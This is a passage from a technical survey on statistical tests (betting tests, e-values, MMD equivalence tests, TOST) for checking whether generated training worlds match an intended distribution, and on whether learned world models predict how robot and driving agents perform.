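| 1 | Warehouse | Home | +1 | 1.40 |
| 2 | Home | Office | 0 | 1.40 |
| 3 | Office | Warehouse | −1 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Warehouse | Home | +1 | 1.18 |
| 5 | Warehouse | Office | +1 | 1.65 |

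If 10% of generated worlds are warehouses instead of the intended 20%, the gap is +1 in 18% of pairs and −1 in 8%. At exactly these rates, 150 pairs give the bettor 27 gains, 12 losses and a wealth of 19.2. The next gain leads to a rejection. With a correct generator, gains and losses are equally common, and 150 pairs with 24 of each would leave a wealth of 0.015.

The company can also estimate in advance how many pairs it will need. The expected number before rejection is roughly log(1/α)/γ, where α is the threshold and γ is the average growth of log wealth per pair. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses this rule for a related test. Here γ is 0.0197, which gives about 150 pairs. Being free to stop at any time reduces power somewhat. By 160 pairs the betting test has rejected about two thirds of the time, while a single test planned for 160 worlds a side has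 80% power.

Designers who don't know how the generated worlds differ from the intended ones can learn the bets from the data. Shekhar and Ramdas' kernel version estimates the MMD witness function from earlier pairs and adjusts the stake with a separate rule. The expected number of pairs needed to detect a defect grows roughly as 1/MMD², so the test tends to stop sooner for large defects than for small ones. Designers don't have to guess the defect's size beforehand.

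A common method picks the stake that would have earned the most so far, but the early payoffs came from poor estimates of the witness function. Xu and colleagues instead re-score each past pair with a witness function built from all the other pairs, and pick the stake that would have earned the most on those scores. Their method relies on the pairs being independent draws from fixed distributions. With an added limit on early stakes, it matched or beat every competing method in their experiments, in some cases by more than five percentage points of power.

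Betting doesn't remove the dependence between worlds from one prompt. If 50 warehouses arrive in a row, the bettor can notice the run and profit from it even when P = Q, so the company should place one bet per prompt, using the average of g over that prompt's worlds. The two worlds within a pair may be related, though. For example, to compare two versions of a generator, the company can give both the same prompt and seed. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the test remains valid as long as the pairs are independent and, under the null hypothesis, swapping the two worlds in a pair does not change their joint distribution.

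### E-values from classifiers

The bettor's wealth is an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. E-values from successive independent samples can be multiplied. If July's worlds give 4 and August's give 6, the product is 24, which exceeds the rejection threshold of 20, although neither month's e-value does alone. Multiplying them is valid even if the company collected the August sample because July's looked suspicious. Dependent e-values can also be averaged. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) averages the two e-values obtained by training on one half of a dataset and testing on the other, then swapping the halves.

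Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, build a classifier test from e-values. The worlds arrive in batches, and each batch goes through three steps:

1. A classifier trained on the earlier batches estimates the probability that each new world is generated.
2. The e-value for the batch is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct labels, divided by the probability from guessing with the batch's own label frequencies.
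3. The test multiplies this into the running product, then adds the batch to the training data.

Suppose a batch has two reference and two generated worlds, and the classifier gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. Guessing would give each label a probability of 0.5. The e-value is the product of the classifier's probabilities, each divided by 0.5, which is 1.2 × 1.4 × 0.8 × 1.6 ≈ 2.15. Every batch after the first is used for testing, then for training the classifier.

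On photographs of facial expressions, the method had less power than three ordinary classifier tests when samples were small, but it reached full power before they did. Its Type I error stayed below 5%. Batches of 16 or 32 needed the fewest images. Batches of eight sometimes lowered the power, which Pandeva and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The guarantee covers checks only at the end of each batch.

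### Detecting when a generator changes

A betting test is slow to detect a generator that starts out correct and goes wrong later. In the warehouse example, a wealth of 0.015 after 150 good pairs would have to grow more than 1,300-fold to reach 20, which takes about 2.4 times as long as growing from 1 to 20.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this by opening a new bet of 1 unit at every step and tracking the total wealth of all the bets,

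Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜrₜ).

The return rₜ is the bettor's function evaluated on the newest item minus its average over a fixed calibration set, so the monitor needs no new reference world at each step. The company could use its scans as the calibration set. If the alarm threshold is M = 1,000, the monitor runs for at least 1,000 worlds on average before a false alarm. This guarantee is weaker than a 5% lifetime error rate, since the monitor will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough. The proof also requires a large calibration set, though 30 items were enough in the paper's experiments. The bettor must not use that set to choose the function.

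Some of the bettors tested learn from embeddings, and one asks a language model to propose yes-or-no questions. When the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, the language-model bettor detected the change fastest. On clinical notes drafted by an AI system that had received an update, the embedding bettors were faster, because the update had changed the structure of the notes as a whole. An average of the two types was the fastest or nearly the fastest in every setting, so it suits a developer who expects a generator to change but can't predict how.

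### Generators that adapt to the agent

Suppose the company's generator makes more warehouses after the robot fails in one. Each world then depends on what happened before, so the worlds are neither independent nor identically distributed. The intended distribution may also change by design. If the schedule sets 10% warehouses in the first week, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, a generator that follows it perfectly will fail a test that compares all three weeks' worlds with a first-week reference sample.

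| Test | What it requires | With an adaptive generator |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test with MMD or a classifier, on all logged worlds | Worlds are exchangeable if P = Q | Not valid |
| The same test on a new batch from a frozen generator | The batch is independent, given the history | Valid for that version |
| Betting on pairs | Each reference world comes from the current target | Valid at any time |
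| Betting against stated shares | The designers fix each share before the world appears | Valid at any time |
| Monitor with a fixed calibration set | Worlds are independent and the target stays the same | Not valid |

Shekhar and Ramdas extend their test to distributions Pₜ and Qₜ that may depend on everything observed so far. The null hypothesis is that the target and the generator have the same distribution before each pair is drawn, given the history. Under this hypothesis the gap still averages zero, so the Type I error stays at or below 5%. The company needs a source that can produce a world from the current target on demand, such as a layout script that follows the schedule. Its 500 scans can't be that source because they represent one fixed mix.

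Stated shares need no reference worlds. If πₜ is the share of warehouses scheduled for world t, and wₜ is 1 when that world is a warehouse and 0 otherwise, the update is

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(πₜ − wₜ)).

With a scheduled warehouse share of 30% and a stake of 0.5, the wealth is multiplied by 0.65 for a warehouse and by 1.15 for any other site. If the generator follows the schedule, the average factor is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 1.15 = 1. The share may depend on the robot's past failures, but the designers have to record it before the generator makes the world. If they set it afterwards, they can make it match any mix.

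The company can also keep its ordinary tests by freezing the generator and the robot's record at a checkpoint, then generating a new, independent batch. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) describes this sequence for auditing the risks of changing models. The auditor chooses the candidate from past results, then draws a fresh batch from a declared audit distribution, which may also depend on those results. Testing at repeated checkpoints still requires a correction for multiple testing. Each test covers the worlds that the frozen generator would make, not those in which the robot has already trained.

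Betting tests can miss errors that change direction. If the generator makes too many warehouses one week and too few the next, a bet learned from the first week loses wealth in the second. The company can run a separate bet for each week, each starting with wealth 1, and average the final wealths. The average is still an e-value, so rejecting when it reaches 20 keeps the Type I error at or below 5%.

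## Deciding that generated worlds are close enough

An ordinary two-sample test measures evidence that P and Q differ. Designers who want to approve a generator need evidence that P and Q are close, and there are two reasons the ordinary test is bad at providing it.

A test may miss a real difference because it has too little data. With 20 worlds, the robot company's test usually failed to detect that the generator made warehouses half as often as intended. With ten worlds, it could not detect any shortage at the 0.05 threshold, because even a correct generator makes ten worlds without a warehouse 11% of the time. A team can therefore make its generator more likely to pass by testing fewer worlds.

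A very large sample can also make the test too sensitive. No real generator matches its target exactly, so with enough data the test will reject the null hypothesis even if the share of warehouses is off by only half a percentage point.

### Three null hypotheses

Both faults come from the null hypothesis, so the remedy is to change it. Let D be a distance between P and Q, such as MMD, and let θ be the equivalence margin, the largest value of D the designers will accept.

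| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | D = 0 | P and Q differ, perhaps by very little |
| Robust | D ≤ θ | P and Q differ by more than the margin |
| Equivalence | D ≥ θ | P and Q differ by less than the margin |

A robust test ignores small differences, so it does not reject a generator over them just because the sample is large. It may still pass a poor generator because the sample is too small to reveal the difference. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) counts the credal specification test as a robust test because its null hypothesis also allows a set of distributions. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the generator is close enough to P. Its Type I error is approving a generator that is too far from P, and a small sample makes approval less likely.

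For a single number, the usual equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing drugs. Suppose the company accepts any warehouse share between 18% and 22%. It tests two claims, that the share is at most 18% and that it is at least 22%, and approves the generator only if it rejects both. If 980 of 5,000 worlds (19.6%) are warehouses, the share is 2.9 standard errors above 18% and 4.1 below 22%, so the generator passes. With 98 of 500, the share is still 19.6% but only 0.9 standard errors above 18%, so the company can't approve the generator. A generator with exactly 20% warehouses needs about 3,400 labelled worlds for an 80% chance of passing, and halving the margin quadruples that number.

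### Testing for closeness with MMD

TOST tests one feature at a time. Liu and Gandy test closeness on the whole description, with the null hypothesis that MMD(P, Q) is at least θ, and they offer two ways to set θ.

The normal version generalises a 2023 test by Chen, Meintanis and Zhu to samples of unequal size. It calculates

S = (estimated MMD² − θ²) / (estimated standard error of MMD²)

and approves the generator if S is below −1.645. This relies on the estimate being roughly normal, which is true in large samples when P and Q differ. When they are equal, the estimate follows a different distribution and shrinks faster. Near zero, neither description fits well, and the formula for the standard error can also give too low a value.

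The problem appears when the company compares just one feature, such as average aisle width. With the kernel k(x, y) = xy, the MMD is the gap between the two average widths. Suppose widths have a standard deviation of 20 cm and each sample has 200 warehouses, so the measured gap d has a standard error of 2 cm. The standard error of d² is then about 2 × |d| × 2 cm. If d is near zero, so is the standard error of d², which makes S very negative, and the test approves the generator. If the margin and the true gap are both 3 cm, the test wrongly approves the generator 16% of the time.

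The bootstrap version doesn't use the normal approximation. Qₙ denotes the n generated worlds in the sample, and Pₘ denotes the m reference worlds.

1. By the triangle inequality, MMD(Q, P) ≤ MMD(Q, Qₙ) + MMD(Qₙ, Pₘ) + MMD(Pₘ, P).
2. If the generator is too far from P, the left side is at least θ. Rearranging gives θ − MMD(Qₙ, Pₘ) ≤ MMD(Q, Qₙ) + MMD(Pₘ, P).
3. The right side measures how far the two samples stray from their own distributions by chance. Let η be the value that it exceeds 5% of the time. If the company approves the generator only when θ − MMD(Qₙ, Pₘ) is greater than η, it approves a bad one at most 5% of the time.
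4. To estimate η, the company draws n worlds with replacement from its generated sample and computes the MMD between this resample and the original sample. It does the same for the reference worlds and adds the two distances. After many repetitions, η is the 95th percentile of the sums.

Using the triangle inequality reduces the test's power because it allows for the worst case, in which all the chance errors go in the same direction, and this seldom happens. The table shows both versions applied to the aisle widths.

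| Margin | True gap equals the margin: normal version approves | Bootstrap version approves | True gap is half the margin: normal version approves | Bootstrap version approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 16% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| 10 cm | 8.4% | 1.3% | 87% | 60% |
| 20 cm | 6.5% | 1.3% | over 99% | over 99% |

With a margin of 3 cm, the bootstrap version can never approve anything, because η is 4.5 cm.

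Liu and Gandy found the same pattern in simulations repeated 100 times at the 0.05 threshold. Some used a related distance, the kernel Stein discrepancy, which needs a formula for P instead of a reference sample. They drew 200 observations from a normal distribution and set the margin to match mean shifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations. The normal version of the test had more power throughout, but it made too many errors near the margin, especially when the margin was small. The bootstrap version controlled its error rate.

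Liu and Gandy also tested MMD on handwritten digits, which is closer to generating worlds in the wrong proportions. P contained only images of the digit 1, and Q mixed in a growing share of 3s. The version using a normal approximation again accepted too many bad mixtures, which they attribute to the images having 784 dimensions. The bootstrap version did not, and it accepted Q nearly every time when Q contained no 3s.

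### A margin that the data can support

For that experiment, Liu and Gandy chose the margin from the data. They took the smallest θ at which a perfect generator would pass the bootstrap test at least 80% of the time. This θ is the 95th percentile of the sums in step 4 plus their 80th percentile.

This rule may show designers that their samples can prove very little. One example uses a kernel that is 1 for two worlds of the same type of site and 0 otherwise, and 500 worlds on each side drawn from the intended mix of 50% homes, 30% offices and 20% warehouses. The percentiles are about 0.104 and 0.082, so the margin is 0.185. Moving a share Δ from warehouses to homes gives an MMD of √2 × Δ, so the margin allows a shift of 13 percentage points. A generator with 63% homes and 7% warehouses would therefore count as acceptable. Unlimited generated worlds would lower the margin only to about 0.106,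 because the company still has just 500 scans.

If the designers hold a program for P, they can draw as many reference worlds as they like. With 5,000 on each side, η falls to 0.033. The same η also works for a robust test, since the triangle inequality limits how far the measured distance can exceed the true one. With θ = 0.07, which is a shift of about five points, the company could then reach one of three verdicts:

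- a measured MMD below 0.037 shows that the generator is close enough;
- a measured MMD above 0.103 shows that it is too far away;
- anything in between calls for more worlds.

### Which of two generators is closer

Sometimes the company only has to choose between two versions of its generator. It can then use a relative test, whose null hypothesis is that the new version is at least as far from P as the old one. Bounliphone and colleagues published such a test for MMD in 2016, and the three-sample test that Ribero and colleagues used for machine unlearning serves the same purpose.

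The statistic is the old version's squared MMD minus the new version's, and both use the same reference sample. Suppose the old version makes 55% homes, 35% offices and 10% warehouses, and the new one makes 52%, 33% and 15%. With the site kernel, the squared distances are 0.0150 and 0.0038, so the true difference is 0.0112. With 500 worlds in each of the three samples, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.0054, so a typical comparison would put the new version ahead by about two standard errors. Sharing the reference scans reduces the error because if they happen to include too many warehouses, both distances rise and much of the error cancels.

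When both versions are very close to P, the normal approximation fails here for the same reason as before. The test also only compares the two versions with each other, so the one judged closer may still be far from the intended mix.

### Deriving a margin from consequences

A margin should depend on what a difference does to the robot. MMD offers a direct link, because it is the largest gap in averages over functions of length at most 1. Let f(x) be the robot's probability of success in world x. If f has length B in the kernel's function space, dividing it by B gives a function of length 1, so

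|E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[f(y)]| ≤ B × MMD(P, Q).

With B = 2 and an MMD of 0.05, the robot's average success rate in the two mixes differs by at most 10 percentage points. If the designers can tolerate a difference of only five points, the margin for the MMD is 0.025. With the site kernel and the power rule above, showing that the MMD is below this margin would take about 27,000 worlds from each mix.

This bound concerns one fixed robot that the company evaluates in both mixes. Training adds a step. Let δ = B × MMD, and compare the best robot for Q, which is what training in generated worlds should produce, with the best robot for P:

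1. The best robot for P loses at most δ when it moves from P to Q.
2. The best robot for Q does at least as well in Q as that robot does.
3. The best robot for Q loses at most δ when it moves from Q to P.

So training in the wrong mix lowers performance by at most 2δ, which is 0.20 in the example. This is true if training finds the best robot and the bound B holds for both robots.

For labelled categories, B is easy to calculate. Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of homes, 80% of offices and 50% of warehouses. With the site kernel, B is √(0.9² + 0.8² + 0.5²) = 1.30. The old generator's MMD is 0.122, so the bound on the gap in success rate between the two mixes is 16 percentage points. Subtracting the same constant from all three success rates changes B but not the gap. After subtracting their average, B is 0.29 and the bound falls to 3.6 points. The actual gap is 3.5 points, since the robot's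 success rate is 79% in the intended mix and 82.5% in the generated one.

For detailed descriptions, B is very hard to know. Any two worlds x and y give a minimum for it,

B ≥ |f(x) − f(y)| / √(2 − 2k(x, y)),

when the kernel scores identical worlds 1. Suppose the robot is 70 cm wide, and the company uses a Gaussian kernel on aisle width with a bandwidth of 20 cm. If the robot succeeds 5% of the time in 65 cm aisles and 95% of the time in 75 cm aisles, B is at least 1.9. If the same jump happens between 69 cm and 71 cm, B is at least 9, and an MMD of 0.05 allows a gap of 45 percentage points. If success drops abruptly at exactly 70 cm, no finite B exists.

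The company can fit a smooth curve to the robot's trials and calculate the curve's length. But each trial gives only a success or a failure, and a sharp drop can lie between the widths that the company tried. B also changes as the robot learns, so a margin derived for last month's robot may be wrong for this month's.

### Why a classifier cannot certify closeness

A bound based on total variation distance (TV) does not depend on B. Success probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the averages of any such function under P and Q differ by at most TV, however abruptly the function jumps. For the old generator's site mix, TV is 0.10, so if the robot's success depends only on the site, its success rate can shift by at most ten percentage points.

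TV is hard to measure. With equal numbers of samples from the two distributions, it equals twice the accuracy of the best possible classifier, minus one. A company never has that classifier, only the one it trained, so the accuracy it measures can give a lower bound on TV but not an upper bound. For example, 56% accuracy on 400 held-out worlds suggests that TV is at least 0.12, or at least about 0.04 after allowing for chance.

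The true total variation distance (TV) can be as high as 1 even when every trained classifier does no better than chance. Suppose the generator picks each floor plan from a fixed list of a million realistic ones, and no real building matches any of them to the millimetre. A classifier that had the list could separate the two kinds of building perfectly, so TV is 1, but one trained on 500 buildings of each kind could do no better than chance. This difference would hardly affect the robot, so TV is also stricter than the designers need.

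For a short list of categories, the problem disappears because the company can estimate every category's share. For more detailed comparisons, a classifier accuracy of 50% is only a failure to reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same, with all the weaknesses described at the start of this section.

### Does closeness predict how agents perform?

The bounds above show what closeness guarantees under their assumptions. Experiments can show whether closeness matters in practice, and so far most have used learned models of driving and robot arms. The studies below compare how worlds respond to actions, or how agents score in them. They don't test whether the mix of worlds matches an intended mix.

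Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that developers should not trust a learned world's verdict on an agent until the world has earned it. They propose a ladder of five levels, adapted from standards for safety-critical simulators:

- L0: the world looks realistic, typically by a Fréchet distance such as FVD. This supports no claim about agents.
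- L1: the world responds to actions, and different actions lead to different results.
- L2: the developers declare the conditions and the length of time for which the responses are valid, and the system refuses inputs outside them.
- L3: when something fails outside those conditions, the developers can tell whether the world or the agent was at fault.
- L4: inside the declared conditions, success in the learned world predicts success in reality.

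They measured part of the ladder on two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Each model received 400 starting clips from the nuScenes collection of recorded drives, along with a command for one of eight manoeuvres. A separate model then estimated the manoeuvre and path shown in each generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD with VideoMAE-v2 features (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
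| Fréchet distance on the car's path (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before that average exceeds half a lane (1.8 m) | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos are closer to real ones, but Epona follows commands better, so a developer who chose by appearance would pick the worse model for testing a driver. The gap in ordinary FVD is only 5% and has no error bar, and 400 clips is a small sample for a score that converges slowly. The gap is much larger with VideoMAE-v2 features. The Fréchet distance on paths ranks the models in the same order as the driving measures, which suggests that a distance can be informative if it measures what the task depends on.

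The comparison covers one pair of models, which differ in design, size and training data. Oefinger and colleagues also scored published Vista videos but generated Epona's themselves, through an adapter. They did not measure how well any driving agent performs. L0 gives distances with no significance test. The L1 and L2 measurements compare each video with its own command, so they aren't two-sample tests.

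### Agents inside video models

L4 requires comparing an agent's success in the model with its success outside. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained a video model on robot recordings and ran a robot policy, the program that chooses the robot's actions, inside it. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, judged from the generated frames whether the robot had completed its task.

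They measured true success rates in LIBERO, a conventional simulator of robot arms. They ran OpenVLA, a policy that had supplied some of the training videos, 32 times on each of four groups of tasks, then added random noise to its actions.

| Policy | Tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 56% | 28% |
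| OpenVLA | Long | 47% | 16% |
| With noise of 0.1 | All | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2 | All | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5 | All | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the video model keeps the right order within each half of the table, but the order breaks down when the halves are combined. Averaged over the four groups, OpenVLA without noise succeeds 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the video model. With a little noise, it succeeds 9% of the time in LIBERO but 50% in the video model, which would make the noisy policy look better. The standard error of that 50% is 15 points, so the reversal may be due to chance, but the video model certainly fails to reproduce the more than sevenfold difference in LIBERO. It generates false successes when the actions are unlike those in its training data.

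The 2026 conference version of the work, *WorldGym*, uses policies from real robots and reports that success rates in the model correlate highly with real ones. Paper Notes' summary of *WorldGym* gives the correlation as 0.78. For a different system, *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a higher correlation, 0.989, between eight policies' scores over 4,188 generated runs and their places on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-world trials.

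Even when the correlation is high, the success rates can be wrong, and the agreement may not extend to new policies. Across the four groups of LIBERO tasks, the correlation is 0.98, yet the video model understates success by 16 to 31 points. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. This concern applies to the noisy policies in LIBERO and to any agent that changes through training.

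Developers can test whether one video model agrees with reality better than another by comparing correlations between success rates, though such a correlation is not a two-sample test. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) makes this comparison on WorldGym's tasks. Three policies attempt 17 tasks from ten starting frames each, three times per frame, for a total of 1,530 runs per video model. A bootstrap over the paired results gives a p-value for the difference in correlation between a model and the baseline.

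Distances between sets of videos can sometimes rank policies too. *WorldEval* (2025) found that FID could do this quickly on simple tasks. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) studied what makes a video model reliable for ranking policies, using seven models, eight manipulation tasks and more than 324,000 runs. It found that reliability depends on the metric, the training data and design choices such as how the model represents actions and how much history it retains.

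All of these studies evaluate finished policies. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) is closer to the robot company's problem. It adapts a video model to a simulator, freezes the model, trains a policy entirely inside it, and scores the policy in the original simulator. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies inside WorldGym and tests them on real robot arms. A company could use the same design to check a margin by training one robot in each of several generators at different measured distances from P and measuring how much success in P falls as the distance grows.

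### Return retention

A policy that trains inside a learned model can adapt to the model's errors, for example by avoiding situations that the model gets wrong. Its score then stays high even though the model is poor. Reka's *WorldModelGym* benchmark prevents this by training the policy in the real environment and freezing it before any learned model is used.

The policy then plays under two conditions. In the direct run, it receives observations from the real environment and earns an average total reward of R₁. In the coupled run, its actions still take effect in the real environment, but it receives only the model's predictions as observations, and its average total real reward is R₂. The score, called return retention, is R₂/R₁. If a policy earns 80 points with real observations and 60 with predicted ones, its retention is 0.75.

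When events are random, a correct model can predict a possible future that differs from the one that occurred, so the benchmark gives the model the real observations so far at fixed intervals. The policy must also be competent, because a policy that acts at random earns the same reward whatever observations it receives.

The benchmark has 125 tracks, including 49 Atari games, 50 robot manipulation tasks and 19 control tasks. The announcement describes the method but gives no scores for any model. Retention, a ratio of average rewards, measures how much the model's errors affect one policy, so it is closer to the designers' concern than an FVD score. But it has no null hypothesis or error rate, and it doesn't measure the mix of tasks because both runs take place in the same environment.

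### Policy transfer between environments

When developers rewrite an environment to run faster, they can use the old version as an exact reference. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had coding agents do this for games and a physics simulation. The agents tested each translation's components separately, then tested how they interacted, then ran 100 full episodes with the same random seeds and actions in both versions. Finally, they took policies trained in one version and ran them in the other.

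For that last stage they used TOST, a two-sample equivalence test, on the average score, with a separate margin for each of five environments. Because the test compares only average scores, two environments could pass and still differ in ways that don't affect the policy. They report that all five passed, and the table shows three of them, with standard deviations over ten training seeds.

| Environment (margin) | Trained in | Score in the translation | Score in the original |
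|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (1.0) | Original | 28.01 ± 0.28 | 28.04 ± 0.29 |
| Pong (1.0) | Translation | 28.23 ± 0.18 | 28.22 ± 0.20 |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner (100) | Original | 1398 ± 497 | 1389 ± 511 |
| HalfCheetah (100) | Translation | 1026 ± 636 | 1133 ± 562 |
| Pokémon battles (0.02) | Original | 0.313 ± 0.007 | 0.313 ± 0.007 |
| Pokémon battles (0.02) | Translation | 0.406 ± 0.003 | 0.406 ± 0.003 |

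Pong passes easily, but one HalfCheetah row should not pass. Its averages of 1026 and 1133 differ by 107, and TOST cannot find equivalence when the measured gap exceeds the margin, which is 100 here. The scores also vary so much between seeds that ten seeds could hardly establish equivalence within that margin, unless the test compares each policy's two scores directly.

Another limit is that Karten and colleagues' Pokémon test doesn't measure the gap they care about, which they define as the difference in policy quality from training in one version of the simulator instead of the other. Each policy wins equally often in both versions, so the two simulators appear to behave alike. But policies trained in the original win 31.3% of battles and policies trained in the translation win 40.6%, a difference more than four times the margin.

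They also point out that the transfer test can only detect differences in states the policy visits. A stronger policy reaches states that a weaker one never does, and the two versions may differ there, so they recommend repeating the test as the policy improves.
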